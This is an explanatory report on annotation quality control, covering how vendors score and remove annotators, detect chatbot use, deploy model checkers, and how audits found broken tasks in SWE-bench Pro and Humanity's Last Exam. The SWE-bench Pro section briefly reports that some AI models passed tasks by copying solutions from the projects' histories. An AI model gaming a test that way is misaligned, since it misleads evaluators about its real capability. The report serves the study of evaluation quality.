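Annotators often know little more than outsiders do about how they are scored. In a Verge feature quoted by Longreads, Josh Dzieza writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways data workers in the United States lack control over their work. Keeping the scoring method secret makes scores harder to game, but careful annotators then have more trouble learning from a low score.

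### Assignments, extra checks and promotion

Scores can help a vendor find more errors with the same amount of review. Suppose one group of annotators is 95% accurate, another is 80% accurate, and each labels half of the 10,000 insurance comparisons. Together they make 1,250 errors. Suppose also that the vendor can afford to review 3,000 items and its reviewers catch every error in them. If it picks the items at random, it will find about 375 errors. If it reviews 10% of the stronger group's work and 50% of the weaker group's, it will find about 525.

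If a vendor reviews some annotators' work more than others', it has to score them all by the error rate in their reviewed work. If it simply counts errors, the annotators it reviews most will look worse because checking more of their work finds more errors.

Assigning harder work to the best annotators similarly distorts their scores. An annotator who is right on 95% of easy comparisons and 80% of hard ones will seem to get worse after moving to hard ones. On raw accuracy, she will rank below a colleague who is right on 90% of easy comparisons and has never tried a hard one. To compare them fairly, the vendor has to give both some of the same items or adjust for difficulty.

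Promotion to reviewer is a bigger step, because a reviewer's habits affect many people's work. Someone who labels well may not be good at finding other people's mistakes, so a vendor should test candidates on work that contains known errors. It should be especially wary of promoting people because they agree with the majority. At some vendors, the most trusted annotators also supply the answers for gold items, as they did in Scale's project for OpenAI. If annotators earn trust partly by making the same mistake as the majority, they can put that mistake into the answer key, which then lowers the scores of everyone who avoids it.

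### Whom to remove

A vendor that removes people by score can make two errors. It can keep a careless annotator, whose bad labels go to the customer or back for rework, or it can remove a careful one and pay to recruit and train a replacement. Let P be the probability that someone is careless, K the cost of keeping a careless annotator and R the cost of removing a careful one. Removal is cheaper on average when P × K is greater than (1 − P) × R, which is the same as

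P > R / (R + K).

If keeping a careless annotator costs $2,000 and removing a careful one costs $500, the vendor should remove anyone whose probability of being careless is above 0.20. If "careless" means less than 70% accurate, the newcomer who got 15 out of 20 right has a 0.19 probability of being careless, just low enough to stay.

When a result is this close, it is better to run more tests than to decide immediately. The probability that the newcomer is careless falls to 0.07 if they get 9 of the next 10 right, and rises to 0.48 if they get only 5 right. Reviewing their work more closely while the tests continue also limits the damage from any careless labeling.

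The formula relies on a correct answer key. Suppose 3 of 20 gold items have the wrong answer recorded and the pass mark is 16. An annotator who is right 95% of the time will usually disagree with the key on those 3, and passes with probability 0.81. An annotator who is right on only 85% of the sound items, but shares the key author's misunderstanding on the other 3, passes with probability 0.90. The vendor is therefore more likely to remove the better annotator. The recorded answer to a gold item may be wrong if people with otherwise high scores miss it more often than people with low ones.

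Removing annotators who disagree with the majority can also hide real differences in preference. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer long answers to insurance questions and 30 prefer short ones, two annotators chosen at random agree 58% of the time. If the vendor removes the 30, agreement rises to 100%, even though the remaining annotators are no more careful than before, and the customer never learns that 30% of the original group preferred short answers.

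A dismissal may also have nothing to do with quality. In an essay that Longreads quotes, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026, always abruptly. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". An annotator who loses access without an explanation cannot tell whether the project ended or the vendor found mistakes, and so does not learn how to label better.

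### How scores change behaviour

Once annotators know or guess what the vendor measures, they have a reason to try to raise their scores. An agreement score encourages them to give the answer they expect most annotators to give, even when they know it is wrong, as with the logic puzzle about Anne. Reviewers' marks encourage them to imitate the reviewer. If a reviewer keeps returning short explanations, annotators will pad them, regardless of the guidelines.

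Fear of removal strengthens these incentives. Bianet interviewed a communications expert who worked for an AI laboratory through an unnamed platform. She said the rubrics kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could end their work. For annotators in that position, copying whatever the last reviewer approved is safer than interpreting an ambiguous rule themselves.

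The reporting shows the effects of speed requirements most clearly. The same expert told Bianet that the customer sharply cut the time for each task and that work beyond the limit went unpaid. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes Guardian reporting in which a rater at GlobalLogic, a contractor that worked on Google's Gemini models, described a similar change. Her limit for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

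At Mercor, time pressure also distorted the records. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes how software called Insightful timed the work of Chris, a television writer, to the second. Chris had noticed that colleagues who mentioned running over the limit could be gone the next day, so he turned the timer off while he read instructions and finished long tasks unpaid.

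If many annotators work off the clock, the vendor's records understate how long tasks take. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes and annotators leave 20 unrecorded. A manager who sets the next limit from the records will allow 40 minutes, and annotators who record all their time will look slow. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, by which they mean the use of AI.

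These accounts come mostly from anonymous workers, including some who had left or lost the work, and they cannot establish how common the practices are. But they illustrate how a score can mislead even when the software measures exactly what the vendor intended.

Some annotators stop trying. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Joseph Cox of 404 Media about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Gold items should expose both habits quickly if the annotator cannot recognize them as tests. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) does not report whether any vendor noticed.

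### Annotators who use language models

Pressure to work faster also tempts annotators to use chatbots. A retail expert at Mercor had to write requests that an AI model would fail. According to 凤凰网, the time allowed for each task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they could not answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, had it rewrite the text.

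No vendor has published a reliable rate of AI use by its annotators. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that people lose their work for it "all the time", and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Better figures come from research on crowdsourcing platforms. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Vendors screen more strictly and pay some experts far more, so their rates may be lower. But their annotators also have more money at stake and may use AI systems more skilfully.

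Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer ones overlook some cases. (Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

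The harm depends on the task. In the retail expert's case, a customer can test whether the model fails on her request, whoever wrote it. Preference comparisons are more vulnerable because the customer is buying the annotator's own judgment. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently, but 30% of them start copying the choices of one chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time. Agreement between two random annotators rises from 68% to 71%. But with three annotators per item, the number of wrong majority labels per 10,000 items also rises, from 1,040 to about 1,250, because the copiers all make the same mistakes.

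In this example, an annotator who copies the chatbot agrees with a random colleague 78% of the time, compared with 68% for one who doesn't. If the vendor promotes people with high agreement scores, it will promote those who use the chatbot.

### How well detection works

The most common signs of language-model use in the survey were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 64% of the 44 researchers who had seen it. Nearly a third had noticed very similar answers from different people, and only five used automated detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that model use in written answers cannot yet be detected reliably. Existing methods do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of writing, on text that a person and a model wrote together, and on paraphrased text, which is what the retail expert's rewriting step produces.

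Scale AI uses an AI detector, but the people who review other contractors' work for OpenAI have instructions not to use detectors because "They are not reliable". Cox reports that these reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and that they must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They are also not allowed to use AI in their own work, including Grammarly and translation tools.

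A single clue, such as a detector's flag, is not enough to establish that an answer was machine-written. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written answers and 5% of human ones. If 30% of all answers are machine-written, 87% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of answers are machine-written, more than half of its flags are wrong. An annotator who writes 50 answers unaided has a 92% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

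Repeated flags may not be independent. Someone who naturally writes in a formal or repetitive style could trigger the detector repeatedly, and the pattern would then look like proof of AI use. Reviewers who rely on style can make the same mistake. The contractors' Slack channels contain many examples posted with the question "Is this AI?", and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes, but that answer is based on other contractors' impressions, and nobody in the account knows how often they are right.

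Records of behaviour can help detect AI use without judging writing style. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers surveyed 150 people on Prolific and 100 on Mechanical Turk and logged copying and pasting. They found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of responses, too many to treat each as evidence of AI use. They therefore looked for people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open question. The first rule excludes people who only run their own writing through a grammar checker, because they don't copy the survey's text. The rules can still flag honest people, and they miss anyone whose browser extension inserts the answer without pasting.

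*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording more, including the time between keystrokes, backspaces, mouse movements and switches between windows. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer may pause and correct less than someone composing a reply. But a preference comparison may require no typing, so an annotator can show both insurance answers to a chatbot on a phone, wait a plausible number of minutes and click A.

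Closer monitoring also meets legal resistance. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 over tracking and identity checks on Outlier. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing, but a ruling against Scale could limit the behavioural signals that vendors collect.

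Vendors also have to decide how much to tell the people they suspect. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects must not explain their suspicions to annotators, since anyone who knows the signs can hide them. This leaves a wrongly accused annotator with nothing specific to rebut. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Of the 44 researchers who had seen such use, nine learned of it because workers told them, but Mercor's policy gives its annotators a strong reason to stay silent.

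## Language models that check annotators' work

Human reviewers often recheck only part of a batch, but a language model can read all of it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labels from a model cost 100 to 1,000 times less than labels from people. Vendors therefore use a model to check every item and send the ones it flags to people. This saves money only if the model flags few correct labels, and it improves the data only if the model flags mistakes that people missed.

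### From guidelines to a working checker

The vendor builds a model checker by turning the guidelines into a prompt. In the insurance order, the vendor might ask the model whether the chosen answer contains a false statement about the deductible. The vendor then runs the checker on a calibration set, a group of items that experts have already judged, and rewrites the prompt when the model's verdicts differ from the experts'.

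Scale AI's Archie system automates much of this work. Scale AI said in June 2026 that one feature converts a project's specifications into checking tasks, cutting setup from days to minutes. Another, called auto-hillclimbing, repeatedly revises the prompt so that the verdicts better match the calibration examples. Ready-made checkers cover truthfulness, consistency and whether an answer follows its instructions, and more elaborate ones can search the web or debate. Archie also groups errors by type, which could help a manager see that many annotators are misreading the same rule. Before deployment, Scale requires Archie to match expert reviewers on pre-delivery checks, but the company publishes no results from that test and doesn't say what counts as a match.

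The score on the calibration set overstates how good the chosen prompt is. Suppose a vendor tries 20 prompts on 100 expert-judged items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 91% by luck. Similar prompts make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the vendor still needs to test the chosen prompt on new items to measure its accuracy fairly.

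A model can also check the reasons annotators give. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared responses from AI agents that might leak private details, and explained each choice. A model scored how specific each explanation was. The researchers then personally reviewed the annotators with many flags and removed those whose work they confirmed was poor.

*Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features mentioned in adverts, used a model's labels to score 44 annotators. Two did badly, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23 against the model, while the kappa between human annotators was 0.64. The researchers reread all 30 of the pair's records and confirmed that both had misunderstood the task. They replaced the pair's labels with the model's, and kappa between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. The manual review is much better evidence of improved data than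 this rise, because copying the model's labels raises agreement with the model whether or not the new labels are better.

### Scale AI's debate experiment

In 2025, Scale AI tested a checker for PhD-level reasoning problems that had already passed through several human experts. Two models solved each problem separately. If they disagreed with each other or with the annotator's solution, they debated over several rounds, and a third model gave the verdict. Scale compared this method with a single model using its largest available reasoning budget.

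Half the answers in each test set were right and half were wrong.

| Test set | Source of the wrong answers | Debaters | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions with multiple-choice answers | Written by models | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only expert questions | Written by models | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
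| Scale's private set of over 500 problems of similar difficulty | Submitted by annotators with PhDs | Magistral Small 24B and Qwen 3 32B | Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output |

On the private set, which Scale calls its most advanced, debate caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. Across all the tests, debate raised detection by up to 67 percentage points for the open models and up to 35 for the commercial ones. The share of correct answers wrongly flagged also rose, by 29 percentage points on average. Scale considers this trade-off worthwhile because its main aim is to keep wrong answers from reaching customers.

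The private set is the most relevant to a vendor because it contains mistakes that annotators really made, but it is also where Scale used the weakest models. The experiment therefore can't show how much debate would help a strong model find human errors, and the 59-point gain is probably a poor guide to what a vendor would get from the models of late 2026. Scale also treated its final reviewers' verdicts as correct, so when the debaters caught a mistake that those reviewers had missed, the test counted it as a false flag.

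### How many flags are real errors

Like an AI detector's flags, a model checker's flags are less reliable in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, than in a test set that is half wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checker catches 82 of them. Suppose also that it flags 30% of the correct answers. (If the average false-flag rate rose by 29 points, it cannot have ended below 29%.) The checker then flags 270 correct answers as well, so only 82 of its 352 flags, or about 23%, are real errors. In general, the share is

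et / (et + (1 − e)f),

where e is the error rate of the data, t is the share of errors the checker catches, and f is the share of correct answers it flags.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 410 | 150 | 73% |
| 100 | 82 | 270 | 23% |
| 20 | 16 | 294 | 5% |

Whether debate is worth using also depends on the error rate. If 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong, switching from a single model to debate finds 59 more errors but adds 261 false flags, more than four for each additional error found. In the balanced test, it would add only one false flag for every two additional errors found.

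The checker is still useful in this example. Experts who read 352 randomly chosen answers would expect to find about 35 errors, while the 352 flagged answers contain 82. But the experts must be willing to overrule the checker. If they wrongly "correct" 10% of the 270 false flags, they introduce 27 new errors and lose a third of the benefit. If the vendor instead discarded every flagged answer, the error rate would fall from 10% to 2.8%, but the vendor would lose 270 correct answers, which may well come disproportionately from the hardest problems.

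Published audits show similar patterns. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity tests when at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. Another model checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources. It marked the official answer wrong in 23.8% of cases, right in 65.4%, and uncertain in most of the rest. No human experts confirmed these results. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), experts had found flaws in 9 of 373 questions. The best combination of automatic signals flagged 11 questions, which included only 4 of the 9 flawed ones but was still far better than chance.

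Flags are much more reliable when errors are common and easy to recognize. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), people judged about 30 of 100 school-level mathematics questions invalid, and OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. Nearly all the faults were in the automatic grading, and only about one of the 30 questions had a wrong answer key.

A vendor can also reduce false flags by acting only when the checking model is confident. Nahum and colleagues had a group of four models relabel 640 examples that people had labeled for factual consistency. When the models disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong about 46% of the time, and more than two-thirds of the time when the models' confidence was above 95%. But a higher threshold misses errors that the models are less sure of.

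### Fewer flags at final review

Scale AI credits the debate system with reducing the share of items flagged at its final human review from 9% to 1%. That drop is roughly consistent with the test result. If 90 of 1,000 items are wrong and the vendor fixes the 82% of errors that the checker catches, about 16 errors remain. Reviewers who find most of those would flag a little over 1% of the items.

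But the figure counts reviewers' flags, not independently confirmed errors, so a much weaker checker could produce the same result if the reviewers also became less careful. Suppose the checker removes only half the errors, leaving 45. Reviewers who notice one error in five will then flag 9 items, or 0.9%. Scale could tell these cases apart by planting known errors after the model check.

### The live assistant

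Scale AI also used the debate system to advise annotators while they worked. A model summarized the debate and pointed out possible mistakes without giving the correct answer. On one internal project, 15% of contributors engaged with the suggestions, and 87% of them changed a wrong answer to a right one.

The 87% covers only the people who chose to engage, and is equivalent to about 13% of all contributors. People may also have been more likely to engage when they already doubted their answer, and some would have found the mistake on a second attempt without help. Scale reports no comparison group and doesn't say how many people abandoned a correct answer after a false alarm, which would be a serious concern if false alarms were as common as in the example above. A fair test would show the suggestions to a random half of contributors and compare the final accuracy of everyone in both halves.

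Checking annotators with the same system that advised them is also less informative, because an annotator who accepts the system's mistaken reasoning will submit an answer that it is likely to approve. Tamber and colleagues limited their assistant's influence by showing its summary only after an annotator had submitted a choice and an explanation. The summary listed what each response contained without judging it. Annotators could then revise their answers, and a vendor that stores both versions can see how much the assistance changed them.

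### Model checkers compared with experts

Independent researchers have compared language-model checkers with experts on several kinds of work. None of these comparisons included a vendor's own checker, and the models err in different directions.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model agreed with two of the paper's authors on 88.3% of the answers when grading responses to legal questions. The model rejected 15% of the answers that the authors accepted, often because an answer was true but not specific enough, and accepted only about 3% of those they rejected. These rates are much better than those in the example based on Scale's experiment, but if 10% of the labels were wrong, more than half of the model's flags would still be false. The authors also had the official answers, which annotation projects seldom provide.

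In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of 731 coding tasks published by Scale AI, in which OpenAI's agents were more lenient than people. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often. The engineers formed a view before they consulted the automated analysis, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

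In medicine, a newer model corrected labels that an older one had helped to make. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited a set of medical risk scores for which GPT-4 had extracted the facts from patients' notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each score five times without seeing the existing label, and the researchers kept a result only if at least four runs agreed. For 50 cases on which the old and new labels disagreed most, doctors then worked out the scores themselves, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the doctors' scores in 74% of these cases and the old ones in 20%.

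The researchers chose the most disputed cases, so the 20% is not the accuracy of the whole dataset. They estimate that at least 27% of the test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate. Only one doctor, a co-author, judged each case, and the model still differed from the doctor in 13 of the 50. Those differences are a strong reason to have people decide such disputes instead of automatically accepting the model's label.

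### Errors that models and people share

The Archie process is designed to make the checker agree with expert reviewers, so it can reproduce their biases without revealing them. Suppose the experts who judged the calibration set prefer long insurance answers even when the extra detail is irrelevant. A prompt that rewards length will then score better, and the vendor will choose it. The checker will apply this preference to all 10,000 comparisons, and a later test against the same experts will show high agreement.

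Experts who see a model's suggestions while building the calibration set can also start to label like the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that models looked significantly better when the answer key came from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Meta's Llama 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the people.

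Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the errors of different model judges coincide. They convert n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

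Those three judges were right 92% of the time on average when they chose the better of two answers. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the large models' errors and those of the small ones, but adding small models to the panel also adds their many mistakes.

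Overlapping errors matter most when annotators use chatbots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a question with four options, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Suppose an annotator copies 100 wrong answers from a chatbot, and the checker's model also gets 50 of those questions wrong. At the 60% rate, it would give the same wrong answer on 30 of them and confirm the annotator's work. Scale's debate procedure has the same weakness, because the debaters have nothing to debate if they both arrive at the annotator's wrong answer.

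People and models can also make the same mistake without copying each other. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 human annotations about published datasets with the help of GPT-4.1 mini and found 26% wrong, even though they had already passed human quality checks. Many of the wrong annotations described human-written labels as model-generated, and automatic evaluation made similar errors.

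Agreement among models against a label is also hard to interpret. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and 125 of its 136 flags survived a second review. On 94 questions, all twelve tested models disagreed with the key and at least eight gave the same answer. Claude's flag survived review for 59 of these, which could mean that the key was wrong or that Claude shared the other models' misconception. The researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to review. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automatic grader. Its possible explanations include shared training and unwritten conventions among the human raters. If unwritten conventions are the cause, the vendor should correct the guidelines before retuning the checker.

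When the model and the annotator make the same error, the model does not flag it, so a vendor cannot find these shared errors by reviewing flagged items. Nahum and colleagues had experts judge only the labels that the models disputed, and treated the rest as correct. As with double entry, a vendor can estimate how many errors the checker misses only if experts also judge a random sample of unflagged items blind. In the example with 1,000 answers, 18 of the 648 unflagged ones are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain only about three errors.

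Statistical methods can estimate an error rate by combining a few expert labels with many model verdicts, but they may not greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that no such method can cut that number by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the same limit applies to a checker that is no more accurate than the annotators, an audit that needs 500 expert labels without the checker would still need at least 250 with it.

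## What outside audits have found in vendor-made data

Customers keep the training data they buy from vendors secret, so outsiders can't re-check it and instead re-check public benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. (Scale AI's "benchmark tasks" are gold items, which are unrelated.) When a vendor publishes a benchmark and describes how it checked the contents, anyone can download it and look for errors that got through.

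A vendor's public benchmark may be better or worse than the data it delivers to customers. The vendor has reason to take extra care because its name is on the benchmark and it knows rivals will examine it. But a benchmark has to be difficult for the best models, and difficult items are easier to get wrong and harder to check. There is also no paying customer to send it back. Outsiders have closely examined two of these benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI built, and Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale built with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization.

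### How Scale built SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro tests AI agents on programming. Each task gives the agent the code of a real software project and a description of a fault to fix or a feature to add. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale took the tasks from the projects' histories, looking for pairs of successive versions in which the newer one resolved an issue. The developers' change became the reference solution, and the tests they had added or altered became the hidden tests. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and Scale published 731 of the tasks.

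Developers write tests for the solution they chose, so a test may require a function name or error message that another correct solution wouldn't use. Scale therefore had people rewrite each problem description and add a list of requirements, along with any function and class names the tests relied on. If a test checked for an exact error message, the requirements were supposed to include it.

To check the tasks, Scale used software to run the reference solution against the tests several times and dropped any task with inconsistent results. People also read the tests and removed those that were too broad or irrelevant to the task description.

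In one experiment in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the added requirements and names, and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that correct solutions may fail the original tests and attribute the drop to this, though some of the added text may simply have been helpful. In either case, a correct solution could fail if the writers forgot a detail.

### OpenAI's audit

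OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for that older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, when it published its audit. By then, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the results of the two reviews described earlier, which were 27.4% for its agents and 34.1% for its engineers. The agents could open each project and run its tests, which helped them tell a real omission from a detail that a programmer would find in the nearby code. OpenAI sorts the faults into four main kinds:

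- tests that reject correct solutions because of how the programmer wrote them
- descriptions that omit something the tests require
- tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass
- descriptions that mislead the agent or contradict the tests

Other people had already reported such faults. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the project's developers had accidentally made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the hidden tests date from before the fix, so an agent that programs the operator correctly fails. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated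 that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had received no reply after reporting the problem to the benchmark's maintainers.

OpenAI's figure also has weaknesses. The company does not explain how it combined five engineers' labels into one verdict. "Not broken" was not the most common label on any of the 286 tasks the engineers reviewed, yet OpenAI counts only 249 as broken, so it must have used a stricter rule than taking the most common label. OpenAI also doesn't mention including tasks it believed to be sound, which would have shown how often the engineers call a good task broken. Any errors among the 445 tasks that nobody reviewed would raise the figure. OpenAI also has an interest in the result because the benchmark ranks its models, although withdrawing its own recommendation did not make the company look good.

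A model can pass 80.3% of a benchmark even when 30% of its tasks are broken. Weak tests accept incomplete work, and a model may guess a detail that a strict test requires or find the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Scale had chosen public projects whose licences discourage AI companies from training on them, but those licences don't stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test.

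### Later reviews of the same tasks

No outside group appears to have rechecked OpenAI's verdicts one by one, but two teams have since reviewed the same 731 tasks. One team is from Scale itself and the company Reflection AI, and its revised benchmark is the nearest thing to a reply from Scale. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the public set.

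The table shows their count for each kind of fault and the original check that came closest to covering it. The last column is partly inferred from the 2025 paper because Scale has not published the original reviewers' records.

| Fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Nearest original check | Likely reason it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | Written requirements | Writers overlooked details |
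| Description contradicts tests | 15 | Human review of tests | A relevant test can still be wrong |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Human review of tests | Reviewers removed tests but didn't add any |
| Grading setup affects the result | 247 | Repeated runs of the reference solution | Other solutions can trigger different faults |
| Description gives away the solution | 22 | Rule against prescribing the implementation | Writers worked from the solution and tests |
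| Other | 21 | None in particular | Mostly rewording |

The 66% is not an error rate comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 tasks are in the grading-setup row, and many of those changes only limited which tests the software ran. The first three rows, which roughly match OpenAI's four kinds of fault, add up to 190 tasks, or 26%.

That is close to the result from OpenAI's agents, but the resemblance may be partly luck. An earlier automated audit by Dan and colleagues had flagged 387 tasks, which engineers revised before the final rounds of checking. The count seems to leave out those revisions, since its 391 repairs are exactly the ones made in the final rounds.

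The original automatic check was limited because it ran only the reference solution, which the developers had written the tests for. A second programmer working from the description alone would have exposed many of the missing details. Scale added this step when engineers edited descriptions after the last audit. Another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from each edited description, and Scale kept the edit only if that solution passed.

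The description of one task left out a detail that agents needed to pass. It told them to fall back on the name of an application's folder, so they reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No agent in Scale's trials had solved the task before the repair, and all five that Scale tried afterwards did.

Stronger agents only partly explain why the faults came to light, though Dan and colleagues give them most of the credit. Of the 200 tasks flagged in the last audit, 39 came up only when strong agents attempted them. The other 161 came from comparing the description, tests and reference solution, without running any code. Engineers later rejected some of the flags, but a patient reader could have found many of the real faults in 2025. That search would have been expensive, since 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, about two hours per task.

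On the revised benchmark, the best system solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and each task is solved by at least one system, so few of the remaining tests can be impossible to pass. The result is less useful for detecting weak tests, since those make a high score easier to reach.

The second team, Aggarwal and Hu, gave two language models (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) the description and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026). For 258 of the 731 tasks (35%), both models' answer was no. This figure covers only tests that are too strict. In more than half of the 258 tasks the problem was mild, such as a test that accepts only one wording of a message when others would do.

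Aggarwal and Hu also measured how often the two models are wrong. Of tasks already known to be too strict, the pair flagged 89%, but only 78% of those that came from SWE-bench Pro. Of tasks known to be sound, it flagged 4%, all of them from the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. If t is the share of faulty tasks that a checker flags and f is the share of sound ones, the true share of faulty tasks is roughly

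(flagged share − f) / (t − f).

With t at 78% and f at 4%, the formula gives 42%. If the models were wrong about 15% of sound SWE-bench Pro tasks, it would give 32%. Nobody has measured that error rate. The review also isn't fully independent of OpenAI's audit, because the SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be too strict came from a repair project that drew partly on that audit.

### Humanity's Last Exam

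Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult academic questions with fixed answers. Leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests, which made it hard to tell the models apart, according to the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers collected questions from many outside contributors. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question went to human review only if leading AI models failed to answer it correctly. The human review had two stages and was followed by a period of public review.

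The first step tends to raise the share of faulty questions, because a model is marked wrong both when a question is too hard for it and when it answers correctly but the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and that models solve 80% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones get through the filter, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. If the models solved 90% of the sound questions, it would rise to about 34%. The same arithmetic applies to a model checker's flags.

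Human review did not remove these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check whether the answer was right. That may be enough time to see that a question is clear and belongs in the exam, but not to solve a problem at the edge of someone's field. Scale's blind review of its own PhD-level problems is much more demanding.

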